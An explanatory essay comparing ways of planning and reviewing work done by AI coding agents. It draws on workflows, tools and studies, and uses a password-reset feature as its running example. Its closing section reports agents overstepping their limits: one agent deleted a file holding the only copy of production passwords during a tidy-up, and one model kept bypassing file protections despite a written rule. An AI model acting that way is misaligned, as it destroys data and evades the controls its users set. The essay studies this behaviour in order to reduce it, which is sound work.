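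Neither company recommends telling the agent less about the desired result. Anthropic now encourages developers to replace simple written specifications with richer references, such as a working mock-up of a page, a function from another project or a detailed test suite. A test suite fits this view because it fixes outcomes, but it can be far longer than the code it checks, and no developer will read one that long in 15 minutes.

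OpenAI also expects more from a plan than from a prompt. Its GPT-5.5 guide recommends that implementation plans include the files and interfaces involved, failure behaviour, privacy and security considerations, and open questions that materially affect the work. Including open questions is hard to reconcile with the decision-complete plans that OpenAI requires in Codex's plan mode.

### Choices nobody thought to mention

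The 110-word plan was easy to write because the earlier table had listed the decisions. A developer who starts from "Add password reset by email" may not know that tokens need hashing or remember that some customers use single sign-on. Critics of short plans can fairly object that nobody can predict which omitted choices will matter.

A longer plan helps with some of these. An agent that writes several pages about password resets will probably mention hashing, and a developer who reads that far will learn about it. But even a long plan can't include a choice that neither the agent nor the developer has thought of.

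Supporters of short plans can get much of the same benefit by looking for missing choices before they write the plan. Anthropic suggests asking Claude for a "blind spot pass", in which it searches the code and the web for things the developer doesn't know to ask about. One sample prompt is for a developer who has to add a login provider and knows nothing about that part of the code. O'Reilly's essay proposes having a second agent attack the draft by looking for missing failure modes and for ways a program could meet the written criteria and still defeat their purpose. In the booking application, either search could find the single sign-on code and lead the agent to ask about it. The developer would then add a line to the plan and discard the rest of the findings.

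Neither source measures how many important choices these searches find. Anthropic's advice describes how one employee works, and the company sells the model that does the searching.

Broadly worded constraints can also cover choices that nobody listed. Suppose the application sends error reports to an outside monitoring service, and a failed reset would put the whole link in a report. A plan whose only constraint is "store the tokens hashed" allows this, but the constraint "nobody but the owner of the email address can obtain a working link" rules it out, even if the author never thought about error reports. However, a broad constraint is harder to test, because the tester has to think of the ways somebody might obtain a link.

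Anthropic suggests starting a plan with the decisions the developer is most likely to change, such as data models and anything users will see, and ending with mechanical work. This order helps with matters of preference, but it could put token storage near the bottom, since users never see it and few developers have a preference about it. For a security feature, ordering the decisions by possible harm would be safer.

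Anthropic concedes that some surprises will come up only during the work, however thorough the planning. It recommends telling Claude to choose the conservative option when it has to depart from the plan, record the departure in a notes file and continue. Wang and Liu would have the agent stop and ask if it needs data it isn't authorised to use, faces an irreversible migration, or can't judge a high-risk consequence. Both rules depend on the agent noticing that they apply, so an agent that considers token storage routine won't stop to ask or leave a note about it.

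## The case for agreeing the design early and then reading the code

A developer who approves a plan, long or short, still has to decide how closely to read the resulting code. Some developers think the code should get most of their attention. They agree on the design with the agent in a short document, let the agent work out the details, and then read the code it wrote.

People who favor agreeing the design early and then reading the code object to long plans because reading one saves little work later. A plan that spells out every edit can be about as long as the code, and the code may turn out differently because the agent writes the plan before trying any of the changes. A reviewer who wants to know what customers will run still has to read the code, and so reads much of the same material twice.

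Dexter Horthy of HumanLayer makes this argument now, but in 2025 he taught something close to the opposite.

### Horthy's change of mind

In Horthy's earlier method, "research, plan, implement", the agent studied how the relevant code worked and wrote down its findings. It then wrote a plan with file names, code snippets and tests, and carried it out. About 10,000 people downloaded HumanLayer's prompts for the method, according to ZenML's *Evolving AI Coding Agent Workflows from Research-Plan-Implement to CRISPY* (2026), a write-up of a talk Horthy gave in March 2026.

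People were supposed to focus their review on the plan. Horthy (2025), in *No Vibes Allowed*, argued that one flaw in a plan can turn into many flawed lines of code. His team still reviewed code, he said, but a technical leader could follow how the system was changing by reading plans instead of large diffs. He already saw that longer plans made the agent more reliable but were harder to read.

Reviewing a plan first only saves time if the plan is much shorter than the code. Thomas Dietert's slides *Slop is a Skill Issue*, which teach the method, contrast 300 lines of plan with thousands of lines of code. HumanLayer's users were getting plans of about 1,000 lines for about 1,000 lines of code. The code often differed from the plan, so careful reviewers read both. ZenML adds that engineers who had worked hard on reviewing a plan stayed attached to it even when the code diverged from it.

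Plans of 1,000 lines are probably unusual, since the saved plans that Abubakar and colleagues found averaged fewer than 1,000 words. Horthy's complaint therefore applies to plans that spell out the code, and much less to plans like the one-page password reset plan.

In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) says that HumanLayer had also tried a more extreme approach in July 2025, when it stopped reading code altogether, as the software company StrongDM has since done. Eventually the agent hit a problem it couldn't solve, even with careful prompting and research. While the site was down and users were angry, Horthy had to search for the cause in code he had stopped reading three months earlier. In Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he says that by November and December it was easier to rebuild the software from scratch than to repair it.

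By March 2026 he had reversed his advice and was telling developers to read all the code and stop spending their time on very long plan files. "We tried not reading the code for like six months," he said, as quoted in ZenML's *Evolution from RPI to CRISPY* (2026), and it "did not end well".

This is one small company's experience, with models more than a year old. Horthy thinks newer models still have the problem. He told Heavybit that he had asked Anthropic's Fable to restructure 5,000 lines of his company's ugliest interface code. He gave it fairly specific guidance, he said, but it introduced patterns that made the code worse. He conceded that he couldn't prove his general claim, because no good benchmark measured whether a model keeps a codebase easy to change.

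Abenhaïm's large change worked without any human code review, but his report may be too early to count as a counterexample. It covers about thirty sessions with the finished program, and the damage Horthy describes took months to appear.

### What a person decides at each stage

Horthy's replacement method splits planning into smaller stages. Each stage has its own prompt with fewer than 40 instructions, because models follow long lists of instructions unreliably, as they did with the old planning prompt.

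In the first stage, the agent turns the request into questions about the existing code, such as how an endpoint works or which background jobs handle a certain kind of data. It then answers those questions in a new session that doesn't include the request. Horthy hides the request because, as he told The Humans in the Loop, a model that has been told what the developer wants to build returns opinions about how to build it. The developer can correct factual errors in the answers but doesn't have to make design decisions yet.

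Most decisions come in the design discussion, a document of about 200 lines. It describes the current and desired behaviour, the code patterns the agent intends to follow, the decisions already made and the questions still open. Listing the patterns is useful because agents often copy outdated code. For the password reset, the list might show that the agent plans to use an email function the company is retiring. The open questions should include the one about single sign-on. According to HumanLayer's *Skills and workflows reference*, each decision stays open until the user gives a clear answer, whereas Codex can fill a gap with a default. Horthy also sends the document to his co-founder, who owns most of the codebase, before the agent writes any code.

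The next step is a structure outline of about two pages, compared with eight for a full plan. It lists the phases of work and how to test each one. ZenML compares it to a C header file, which lists a program's functions and types without their code. The developer checks the order of the phases and corrects any misunderstandings.

The order matters because agents tend to finish all the database changes, then all the services, then the web pages, so nothing works until the end. HumanLayer instead wants vertical slices, each of which makes a small part of the feature work from end to end. The first slice of the password reset might let a test user set a new password through a fixed link. The next could create real tokens, and another could send the emails.

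The agent then wrote the same kind of detailed plan as before, but the developer only spot-checked it. HumanLayer has since dropped this stage from its standard workflow and now describes the detailed plan as part of a legacy method. In about a year, the company went from treating the plan as the main thing to review to usually not producing one.

During implementation, the agent normally pauses after each slice so the developer can check it. It then opens a pull request, and people review the code. If the change is at least 300 lines across five or more files, the agent can add a walkthrough with the steps in order, excerpts from the diff and the results of its checks.

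For a 1,000-line feature, the developer reads about 1,200 lines plus a two-page outline, while someone who reads both a full plan and the code reads 2,000 lines. That is still more than reading the code alone, so the early documents are worthwhile only if they prevent enough rework. Horthy estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, but his company sold software for this way of working until another firm, Factory, acquired it in November 2026.

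Smaller changes don't need all these stages. HumanLayer's *Workflow Cheat Sheet* puts about 40% of tasks in a category that goes straight from request to code, including wording changes and fixes for bugs that are easy to reproduce.

### Why agreeing on the architecture isn't enough

For larger changes, Horthy recommends four reviews in order. The product review covers the problem, the desired behaviour and any mock-ups. The system architecture review covers the main components, the data they store and what they send one another. The program design review covers the structure of the code, including its types, function signatures and which functions call which. The last review covers the vertical slices and how to test them.

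Many programs can fit the same architecture, but Horthy thinks people neglect program design because they assume an agent given the right architecture will get the rest right. Suppose the developer and agent have agreed on the endpoints for the password reset, a table for tokens and the existing email provider. The reset page has to apply the sign-up password rules, and the agent can either call the function that already checks them or write a second copy of it.

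Both versions behave the same on the day of release. A year later, the company raises the minimum password length from 8 to 12 characters. One edit changes both pages if the agent reused the function, but if it wrote a copy, the reset page still accepts 8-character passwords until somebody notices. The earlier table listed password rules as an inconsequential decision because the application already had some, but it left out where the code for those rules should go.

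Horthy thinks agents make poor choices of this kind because of how AI companies train them. He describes a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of short programming problems, in which a program crashes because it doesn't check for a missing value. The agent receives the code as it was before a person fixed the bug, and writes its own fix. The evaluator undoes any changes the agent made to the tests, adds hidden tests, and runs the old and new ones. The agent gets full marks if all the tests pass and none otherwise, so a fix that makes the code harder to change can score as well as a clean one.

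Training on such tasks teaches a model to pass tests but does little to discourage it from duplicating a function. The problems caused by a bad design may appear months later, when they are hard to trace back to it. This explanation is plausible, but the companies don't publish their full training methods, so Horthy has to infer them partly from public benchmarks. He mentions newer benchmarks that also check code quality.

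A program design can catch the duplicate function before the agent writes it. The design might include a list of new and modified files and a diagram of which function calls which, as in HumanLayer's *How workflow phases fit together*. In the password reset, the diagram would show whether the new endpoint calls the existing password check.

This is more implementation detail than Monperrus would allow in a specification. He could cover the example by requiring that both pages always apply the same rules. That would be shorter, but the developer would have to foresee the problem to write it. With the diagram, someone who knows the codebase might spot a duplicate function without having thought about password lengths.

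Horthy told Heavybit that he spends about 10 minutes on each of these four documents, aiming for an 80% chance that it is correct, because beyond that point a developer might as well write the code. If mistakes in the documents were independent, all four would be correct only about 41% of the time. So on his figures, a developer should expect to find some design mistakes in the code.

### Böckeler's trials of Kiro and Spec Kit

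Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, came to prefer reading code after trying tools for spec-driven development in September 2025. She gave Amazon's Kiro a small bug to fix (Böckeler, 2025, *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*). Kiro writes three documents, for requirements, design and tasks. In the requirements document, it turned the bug into four "user stories" (short descriptions of what a user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria. In one story, a developer wanted a function to handle edge cases gracefully.

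She gave GitHub's Spec Kit a larger task, a pop-up window summarising data from an existing dashboard. One of her past teams would have rated it at 3 to 5 points, a rough measure of effort. Spec Kit produced many files that repeated one another and the existing code, and some already contained code. She found them tedious to review and wrote, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files." She never finished the feature. She thinks she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running the tool and reviewing its output, and felt much more in control.

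One failure in the Spec Kit trial supports reading the code itself. The agent researched the project and correctly described classes that already existed. It later treated those descriptions as a specification for new classes and generated all the classes again. A reviewer who read only the research notes would have found them accurate and could have approved the work without learning about the duplicates.

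These were brief trials of early versions, and Kiro's poor result came from a small bug of the kind that xAI and HumanLayer would send straight to the agent. Böckeler often writes some form of specification before using an agent and considers this valuable in many situations, but she objects to tools that put every change through one elaborate process. She would rather keep control by working in small steps, much as HumanLayer tries to do with vertical slices.

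### Does the review come too late?

The obvious objection to waiting for the code is that the developer then has the most to read and changes take the most work. A post on the blog apenwarr describes how this can go wrong. An agent does a week's work in two hours, but the change is too large to review at once, so the developer has to split it into pieces that each take five hours to get through review. Then somebody objects to the architecture, which nobody had written down, and the team has to hold the design meeting it had skipped, so the project still takes a week.

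In Horthy's method, the team has that argument over the 200-line design discussion, before the agent has built anything. If the developer later finds a mistake in the first slice, the agent hasn't yet written the slices that would depend on it. The final review should mostly be a check that the code matches what everyone agreed. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, also recommends involving people early, in deciding what the product should do, and then reviewing code where it matters most, such as where automated checks are weak.

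The slices limit the damage only if someone looks at them. HumanLayer lets users run every phase without stopping, and one of its sample prompts tells the agent to do so because the user will "check it at the end". A user who does this faces all the code at once and, under pressure, may not read it at all. Horthy cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI, whose study of 22,000 developers associated high AI adoption with a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. He argues that teams have too many bad pull requests, and that a good one is quick to read because the reviewer already knows the design. He has no measurements of how much faster this makes review.

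Even a late code review normally happens before release. If the reviewer of the password reset finds that customers with single sign-on can set a password, the agent has to redo some work, but no customer has set one yet.

Reviewers can also read the code to check whether the agent followed the plan. For example, the plan may include hashing the application's tokens, but the agent may have forgotten to do it. Omissions are harder to spot in code, so the reviewer needs the list of decisions from the design discussion to check the code against.

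## The case for having the agent ask and keep a record of its choices

In the approaches described so far, people make most of their decisions before the agent starts coding. Supporters of the fourth view think that is too early, because many decisions only come up while the agent is changing the code. They want the agent to ask about important choices as they arise and to record the choices it makes itself. People can then review each decision after it comes up, and rely less on one document to cover everything in advance.

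Suppose the company approves the 110-word plan for password resets, in which a reset ends all the user's sessions. While writing that part, the agent finds that the booking application gives every customer a private link that their calendar app uses to show their bookings. The link works without a login. If the reset leaves the link unchanged, an intruder who has copied it can still see where the customer will be and when. If the reset replaces the link, the customer's calendar stops updating until they add the new one. Calendar links don't appear in any of the plans or in the table of twelve decisions.

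A longer search before planning might have found the link. But even a human team can't capture every requirement in its first design sessions, so Microsoft's *Design Decision Log* recommends logging design decisions as the project goes on.

*Unsupervised Work* (2026), by the developer of the coding agent Acolyte, goes further and argues that plan mode doesn't solve the problem of silent choices. It describes an agent that returns a fifteen-step plan after thirty seconds, and a user who skims the headings, checks that the first and last steps sound right, and approves. The agent has made the same choices it would have made without a plan, but they are now in a document instead of the code. The developer considers this worse than having no plan, because a user who has approved one hesitates to object when the diff looks wrong, thinking they may have agreed to it.

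Choices an agent makes silently can take a lot of work to undo. Acolyte's agent once decided to pass tool calls around as plain text and parse them with pattern matching instead of using structured data. Nothing broke, but undoing the choice later took nearly a week. The essay has no figures on how often people skim, though, and its example shows how much work a silent choice can create, whether or not there was a plan.

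*Unsupervised Work* also recommends finishing the questions before coding starts. The agent and the user would build the plan one step at a time in conversation, and the agent could then work without asking anything. This would probably settle single sign-on, but it would settle the calendar link only if one of them noticed it during the conversation.

### Questions to the user

Several coding agents have a tool for asking the user something. Claude Code's is called AskUserQuestion. As Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains, each call contains one to four questions. A question has a short header and two to four options, each with a label and a description, and the application can add an "Other" choice for a typed answer. A question about the calendar link might look like this:

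> Calendar: Should a password reset also replace the customer's private calendar link?
>
> 1. Replace it (recommended). Anyone who copied the old link loses access. The customer has to add the new link to their calendar.
> 2. Keep it. The customer's calendar continues to update, but anyone who copied the link can still see their bookings.
> 3. Let the customer choose. This adds a tick box to the reset page.
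> 4. Other. Type your own answer.

The format has no field for a default, so here Claude has put its recommendation in a label.

Anthropic says these questions are especially common in plan mode. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has a similar tool, which it uses during planning to confirm assumptions and get the user's input on design decisions. Claude can also ask while it works, but its subagents (helper agents that handle parts of a task) can't use the tool. A subagent that finds the calendar link has to report it to the main agent or make the choice alone.

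Toolmakers also have to decide what the agent does when nobody answers. Claude Code used to continue by itself after a while. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, it now waits by default, and users can set a time limit. As Tsukuboshi (2026) points out in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, when the agent waits, a user who steps away comes back to find that the work has stopped. But a time limit can leave the decision unreviewed, as Codex's assumed defaults can. In the bug report *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a way to switch the limit off, because some people never want the agent to proceed with defaults. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent choose a database table without an answer but make it wait for one about the calendar link.

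### A trial of an agent that asks more

The best evidence for this view comes from *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026). Aporia is a VS Code extension. The programmer types a goal, and Aporia responds with yes/no design questions, five at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank. Programmers can add decisions Aporia didn't ask about, and Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, Aporia changes the code.

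Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, with both tools running the same model. The tasks were to add features to a web application for managing academic conferences, such as control over who could see which details of a submitted paper. The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine of them said its questions raised things they hadn't thought of.

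Afterwards, without access to the code, they described the rules their software enforced. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper's PDF. A mistaken belief like this is serious in a feature that controls access, because the programmer has no reason to go back and check.

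The people who built Aporia ran this small study and chose tasks with many open choices. They don't claim the method suits bug fixes. They also had to judge what counted as a decision in the Claude Code sessions, so the threefold difference is approximate. Aporia asks its questions before it writes the feature, and three participants had trouble changing direction partway through. The study therefore supports asking people questions over handing them a finished plan, but it didn't test the claim that the important questions come up later.

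### What a decision record contains

An answer given in a chat is easy to lose. Some developers use a set of instructions called "grill-me", which has the agent question them exhaustively before it plans. *Chopin*, from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, warns that someone who answers 37 questions this way has no guarantee that the final plan reflects all the answers.

A decision record contains the answer and the reasons for it. Software teams have used them since Michael Nygard described the format in 2011. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping them in a file called DECISIONS.md, with the context, the decision, the alternatives and the consequences of each choice. A later reader or agent would not learn from the code or the tests why someone chose one approach over another.

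When an agent makes some of the choices, the record should also name who decided and state what would reopen the matter. For the calendar link, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | A password reset replaces the customer's private calendar link |
| Context | The agent found the link while writing the code that ends sessions. The approved plan says "a reset ends all the user's sessions" and doesn't mention calendars. |
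| Rejected | Keeping the link, because a copied link would still show bookings. A tick box, because few customers would understand the choice. |
| Decided by | The developer, in answer to a question. The agent recommended this option. |
| Consequences | The customer has to add the new link. The confirmation email explains how. |
| Reopen if | The link stops showing names and addresses, or customers often complain about broken calendars |

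If the agent had chosen alone, the fourth entry would read "the agent; no person has reviewed this". GitHub Next complains that readers of current plans can't tell whether a person or the agent made a choice, whether anyone discussed it, or why one approach was preferred to another. The conversations that would answer these questions are lost in private chat sessions.

Chopin, GitHub Next's attempt at a remedy, is an online editor in which several people and an agent write a plan together. People can start a comment thread anywhere in the plan, and the agent can ask them questions. Chopin logs how each thread ended and how people answered the agent's questions, links each entry to the relevant part of the plan, and updates the links when the plan changes. Someone who reads "a reset ends all the user's sessions" in the plan could follow the link to the discussion behind it.

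Chopin is an early research prototype, and GitHub Next hasn't reported any evaluation of it. When GitHub Next released the code, it advised people not to try the tool yet. The log also appears to cover only points that somebody raised. If the agent writes a sentence into the plan and nobody comments on it, there is no thread to log, although a careful reader could take the missing entry as a warning.

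### Records that someone reads before the merge

A record helps with review only if someone reads it before the team merges the code into the main version. If nobody reads it until a customer complains about the calendar link, it can only help explain what went wrong.

*The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review* proposes attaching the record to the code. A tool extracts a log from the agent's session and submits it with the commit. The log lists the goal, the decisions and their alternatives, the agent's assumptions, and any corrections from the developer. The reviewer then sees a decision such as "kept the calendar link" next to the diff, while it is still fairly easy to change.

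Records that people don't read can also do harm, because agents read them. GitLab's *Decision log* (2026), a design that the company was still working out, would give an agent the log whenever it starts a plan. Agents could also write entries, so one agent's guess from March could become a rule for every agent that later works on sign-in. The design partly guards against this by marking entries as pending or decided and creating a to-do item when someone assigns a pending decision to a colleague.

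Sundial, a tool described in *Yes to Autonomy and Control*, separates the two more strictly. When the agent meets a choice with no precedent, it writes a candidate record, which waits in an inbox until a person accepts or rejects it. The developer has tried this on a handful of personal projects, with around 100 records, and doesn't know how tiring it would be to review the inbox at a larger scale.

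An accepted record can become outdated. *Coding agents love decision records* describes an agent that added an extra layer of code to a new feature to keep it compatible with an obsolete decision about storage. Its author now tells agents to stop and discuss the matter when a task conflicts with an accepted record. A "reopen if" entry would help here because it lists the changes that make a record doubtful.

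### Interruptions and reflex answers

People use coding agents partly so that they can do something else in the meantime, and an agent that stops every ten minutes defeats that purpose. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes one way OpenAI has tried to solve this. In a test version of Codex from September 2026, a question waits in the corner of the screen while the agent keeps working. The user can choose a numbered option, type an answer or skip the question.

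This works well when the rest of the task doesn't depend on the answer. The agent can build the reset page while it waits to hear about calendar links. It is riskier with a question such as single sign-on. The agent may have to redo whatever it builds in the meantime, and a user who sees the finished work may accept it to avoid waiting for the changes.

It is harder to stop users from answering without thinking. One Aporia participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and four found some questions irrelevant. *Unsupervised Work* objects more broadly to multiple-choice questions because the agent has already done the thinking and narrowed the options, so the user only approves a choice the agent framed. It favors having the agent describe the difficulty and ask for the user's instinct.

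Kasibatla and colleagues tried something similar in early versions of Aporia, which made people write their own answer to every question. Testers found this too demanding, so the researchers switched to yes/no questions with an optional comment. Participants using that version reported about the same mental effort as with Claude Code, though a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Open questions are probably worth the effort for a few decisions, such as what the company promised employers about single sign-on. For the rest, an agent could reduce careless answers by asking less often, since someone who has just clicked through nine trivial questions is unlikely to slow down for the tenth.

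### Choices the agent doesn't notice making

Asking and recording both depend on the agent noticing that it has a choice. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tested how visible such choices are once the code exists. He wrote 40 small programming tasks with a model's help, and deliberately left one behavior unspecified in each, such as what a function that computes a sphere's volume should do with a negative radius. Three models then wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that would reveal which behavior the program implemented.

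Reviewing the finished work did little better. When a model received the requirement, the tests and the code and looked for places where the code might depart from what the user wanted, it identified the open point in 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the requirement instead, it identified the point in all 30, but it listed a median of seven points per review, so a person would have to sort through several others to find it.

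This suggests that an agent should look for open choices before it writes the code, and that asking it afterwards what it decided is a poor substitute. Mitsui turns each open choice into a record that a computer can check. Like Monperrus, he compares two versions of a program, but he has the model deliberately make them differ on that choice. The model then runs both to find an input that gives different results. A person picks the result they want, and the input and result become both an instruction to the agent and a test of its code. This produced a usable record for 34 or 36 of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. For the calendar link, the test would be to reset a password and then open the old link. One version shows the bookings and the other shows an error, which is easier to judge than a paragraph about access. Mitsui didn't measure how much of people's time this takes.

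Some tools try to record choices without relying on the agent to point them out. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes one that generates records of small assumptions as the model writes code, because there are too many for people to write by hand. A team may not be able to read them all either, so it would still need a way to put the most consequential ones first.

Mitsui's tasks were single functions, each described in a sentence or two that contained everything the model needed to notice. The request "Add password reset by email" gives no hint that a calendar is involved. An agent has to search the code for every way into an account to find the calendar link. If it just calls the existing sign-out function, it will finish the job without finding anything to ask about or record.

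## How many decisions remain at each level of detail, and how much they matter

A longer plan should leave the agent fewer decisions. How much that helps depends on how often agents guess wrong when a description is short, and on what happens when they do.

### Removing detail step by step

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave agents the same programming tasks with less and less description. The 51 tasks came from ClassEval, a set of exercises in which a model writes a Python class, which bundles data with the functions (called methods) that work on it.

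The fullest version of each task describes every method, covers unusual cases, names the data structures, and gives example calls with their results. The next version leaves out only the examples. The third replaces the descriptions with general phrases, so "add to the job_listings list" becomes "Publish positions". The barest version contains only method names and their inputs.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each class in two ways. In the first, a single agent wrote the whole class and could see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. In the second, two agents each wrote half of the methods without seeing the constructor or each other's work, and a program joined the halves. Chacón Sartori told one of these agents to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries. ClassEval's tests then checked the finished class.

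| What the description contains | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| General phrases | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names of methods and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The single-agent setup is closer to how most people use a coding agent. Each reduction in detail lowered the agent's score by 10 to 12 percentage points, which supports the case for detail. The agent could also guess a lot, since it still passed more than half of the tests when given only names and the constructor.

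Worked examples were especially valuable. Removing them lowered the single agent's score almost as much as the next step, which removed the unusual cases and the names of the data structures. For the two agents, it caused the largest drop of any step, 15 points. This result supports the use of concrete cases as acceptance criteria, which supporters of both long and short plans ask for. However, some of the examples also print the stored data, so the agent can learn about the data structure from them as well as the expected behaviour.

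The figures were nearly the same for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The single-agent figure fell from 86.6% to 55.2%, and the two-agent figure fell from 61.1% to 25.4%.

### A list in one half and a dictionary in the other

The two agents did worse mainly because each could make a reasonable choice that didn't fit the other's. One of the tasks is a class called AssessmentSystem, which stores students' scores and has six methods. One agent created an empty list for the scores and wrote methods that search it for a student, while the other created a dictionary and stored each score under the student and the course.

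Either design would have worked on its own, but the combined class failed all 31 tests because one agent's method tried to store a score under a label in the other agent's list, which Python doesn't allow.

The full description prevents this by naming the dictionary of students and showing what it contains. In another experiment, with 53 tasks, Chacón Sartori gave an agent two conflicting halves of a class, written from method names alone, and asked it to combine them. The agent passed 52.7% of the tests when it had only the method names and 88.9% when it had the full description, about as many as a single agent writing the class from the start.

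Listing the conflicts for the combining agent did not help. It still passed 52.7% with the names alone, and with the full description its score fell to 82.3%. The list showed where the two halves disagreed, but not which half matched the tests. Similarly, marking a decision as open in a plan is useful if the mark reaches a person who can answer, but it probably does little for an agent that has no new information.

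Showing agents the constructor could help as much as fully describing every method. In Chacón Sartori's experiment with 50 tasks, the two agents had a pass rate of 24.9% when given only method names, and 43.5% when they also saw the constructor. Without the constructor, they needed full descriptions of every method to reach the same rate. The constructor can be very short. In AssessmentSystem, it is a single line that creates an empty dictionary.

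That line is implementation detail, which Monperrus would keep out of a specification. It was useful here because two agents had to agree on it without talking to each other. A single agent can usually choose its own data structure and stick to it, so its plan needs such lines less than a plan that several agents carry out in parallel.

The experiment is limited by its model, Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and by its tasks, which are much smaller than a typical change to a real application. The single agent also had an advantage in the main comparison because it could see the constructor. When both arrangements could see it, the two agents were still 15.7 points behind on average. Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that coordination is hard in itself, but the two agents were still instructed to prefer different data structures, so the gap partly reflects those instructions.

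The tests also count all wrong guesses equally. In AssessmentSystem, one agent gave a student with no marks an average of 0.0, while the full description allows for a student to have no average. This hardly matters in a practice exercise, but in a school's records it could make a new student look like a failing one. The pass rates show that detail reduces wrong guesses, but not how many of those guesses a responsible person would have cared about.

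### Requirements that most models infer

A plan can leave out a requirement because any competent developer would know it. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed to tell such omissions from real gaps. Their system, TestJack, checks whether solutions that passed a coding benchmark meet the task's requirements. For each task, an agent writes tests for requirements that the benchmark's own tests miss. TestJack keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it.

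A solution can fail one of these tests because the solution is wrong or because the request is unclear. If the request states the requirement, TestJack counts the solution as wrong. If not, the result depends on how other models handled the same task. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its otherwise successful solutions fail the test. If at most half of the models skip the requirement, TestJack treats it as one a reader could have inferred and counts the solutions that miss it as wrong. If more than half skip it, TestJack treats the request as unclear and doesn't count the requirement against any solution.

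In the password-reset example, most models would probably, without being told, make each link expire, but few would send customers who use single sign-on to their employer's login page. Counting the choices missing from a plan therefore overstates how much the plan leaves to chance.

Yao and colleagues found at least one unclear requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch. In one task, a program's log window had to stop jumping to new entries when a user scrolled up to read older ones. The request introduced a setting that records whether the window "is following the end", but didn't define that phrase. It could mean only that the window is showing the newest entry, or also that automatic scrolling is on. The two meanings give different results only when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution required both conditions, but all 30 solutions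 that TestJack checked required only the first.

Another task asked for alerts when a website goes down and recovers. The program announces a recovery after two successful checks and reports its count of successful checks. The reference solution resets the count first and reports 0, while all seven solutions reported 2. Yao and colleagues say that one sentence and one example would have settled either case. Another program might rely on either detail, even though both look minor.

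TestJack's rule was designed for judging benchmarks, so a company should be careful about using it to decide what to leave out of a plan. A company normally uses one model, and knowing that most models hash their tokens does not help if its own does not. Models may also skip a requirement they understand. As Yao and colleagues point out, training does not reward behaviour that nobody tests, and agents often have instructions to change as little as possible.

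Agreement between solutions is also weak evidence that a request was clear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that a model asked to solve a vague task several times often misreads it the same way each time. This happened on 32% of the problems in LiveCodeBench and over 10% of those in MBPP, two sets of programming problems that researchers had assumed were well specified. When Richter and Papadakis made the descriptions less complete, these repeated misreadings became more than five times as common. The shared mistakes that Monperrus's comparison of two implementers can't catch may therefore be common.

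### A few lines about what is out of scope

Abdo and Brom cited a pilot in which a short statement of scope stopped an agent from going beyond its task. That pilot comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

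Removing the block that stated the scope raised GLM-4.6's rate of going out of scope from 0.0% to 17.1%, and had a similar effect on two other models in Claude Code. Across the 76 scenarios, MiniMax-M2.7 went out of scope in 3 with the block and 16 without it, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3 with the block and 12 without it.

A block like this can do more than many pages of design because it rules out a whole group of actions at once, including some that its author never imagined. The 110-word plan for password resets has two such lines, "No new outside company receives customer data" and "Ask before changing any other part of sign-in". Even a careful page describing the token table would not have the same effect.

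The pilot probably overstates the usual benefit, because Qu and colleagues chose its scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. They then built a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, files and temptations. In that set, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios without a stated boundary and 11.8% of those with one. With this many scenarios, the 2.6-point difference could easily be chance. Stating the scope is still worthwhile because it takes only a minute, but a developer shouldn't expect it to eliminate the problem.

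The choice of tool made a much larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of the 500 scenarios when it ran in Claude Code, but in 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that more often stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed more tasks across the three models that Qu and colleagues tried in both tools, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The researchers had switched off the tools' permission prompts, so a developer who leaves them on would probably see Claude Code go out of scope less often.

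*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that a written rule against bypassing file protections completely stopped two of three newer models from doing so, but Kimi K3 continued to bypass them.

A plan can also set the scope by listing the files an agent may change. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom tested, each task had such a list, and the agent carrying it out made only one undeclared change in the project folder across nine pieces of work. But an agent can still make a bad decision inside a permitted file. For the password reset, it could store unhashed tokens.

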